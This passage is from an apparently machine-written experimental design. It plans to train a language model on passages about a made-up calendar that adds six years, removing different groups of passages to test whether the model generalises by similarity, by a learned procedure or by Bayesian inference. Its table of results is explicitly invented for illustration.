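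- *Matching passages.* 2,000 passages give the Torvel equivalents of the seen years in wording close to the test prompts, with 50 passages for each year.
- *Procedure passages.* 2,000 passages explain the calendar, convert years from other centuries or contain code that adds six. They use different wording and never mention the tested years or their equivalents.

We mix the passages into a billion tokens of the Pile and continue training. We make four versions of the training text: one with all the passages, one without the matching passages, one without the procedure passages and one without a random half of all 4,000 passages. We replace whatever we remove with ordinary text. We train on each version five times, with the data in a different order each time. This makes 20 runs and 20 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train the original model.

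We test all 80 years with five phrasings of the question, such as "Our 1936 is Torvel year". This gives 400 prompts, but we average the five for each year because they aren't independent. We could reasonably fix in advance a similarity measure based on wording and the distance between years. The table gives invented average probabilities of the right answer.

| Passages removed | Seen years, weighted sum | Seen years, procedure | Unseen years, weighted sum | Unseen years, procedure |
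|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 1% | 60% |
| Matching | 1% | 55% | 1% | 55% |
| Procedure | 80% | 75% | 1% | 10% |
| Random half | 78% | 76% | 1% | 52% |

When we remove the procedure passages, results on the seen years are weak evidence, because a model with a procedure could also have memorised those 40 answers. The unseen years are a better test. If 1935 and 1937 are seen years but 1936 isn't, a weighted sum should answer 1936 with 1941 and 1943, the answers for the neighbouring years. A model that adds six should give 1942, or 1932 if it fails to carry the one.

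If the model averaged at least 40% on the unseen years in each of the five full-text runs, we would count that as strong evidence against the strict weighted sum. An average below 5%, with most errors matching the neighbours' answers, would support it. If the model got nothing right and its errors showed no pattern, it might be too small for the task, and we should try a larger one.

If the model did well on unseen years without the procedure passages but badly without the matching ones, that would mean it had learned the rule from the examples instead of the explanations. This would still count against the strict sum, because the right answers for those years never followed a similar context.

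This design doesn't yet separate a learned procedure from inference about hidden causes, since a Bayesian model could also add six. For that, we could make a fifth of the passages come from authors who believe that the difference is seven years. A Bayesian model should then give 1942 a probability of about 80% and 1943 about 20%. If the prompt begins with another conversion that adds seven, the model should change its mind by a predictable amount. Suppose authors who normally add six add seven by mistake 1% of the time. The probability of a seven-year author rises to

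$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 96\%$$

A model that had learned only to add six should hardly react to the extra conversion. One that had learned both procedures might react, but the learned-procedures view doesn't predict that it should reach 96%. We could test the Bayesian prediction further by varying the share of seven-year authors and checking whether the answers change according to Bayes' rule.
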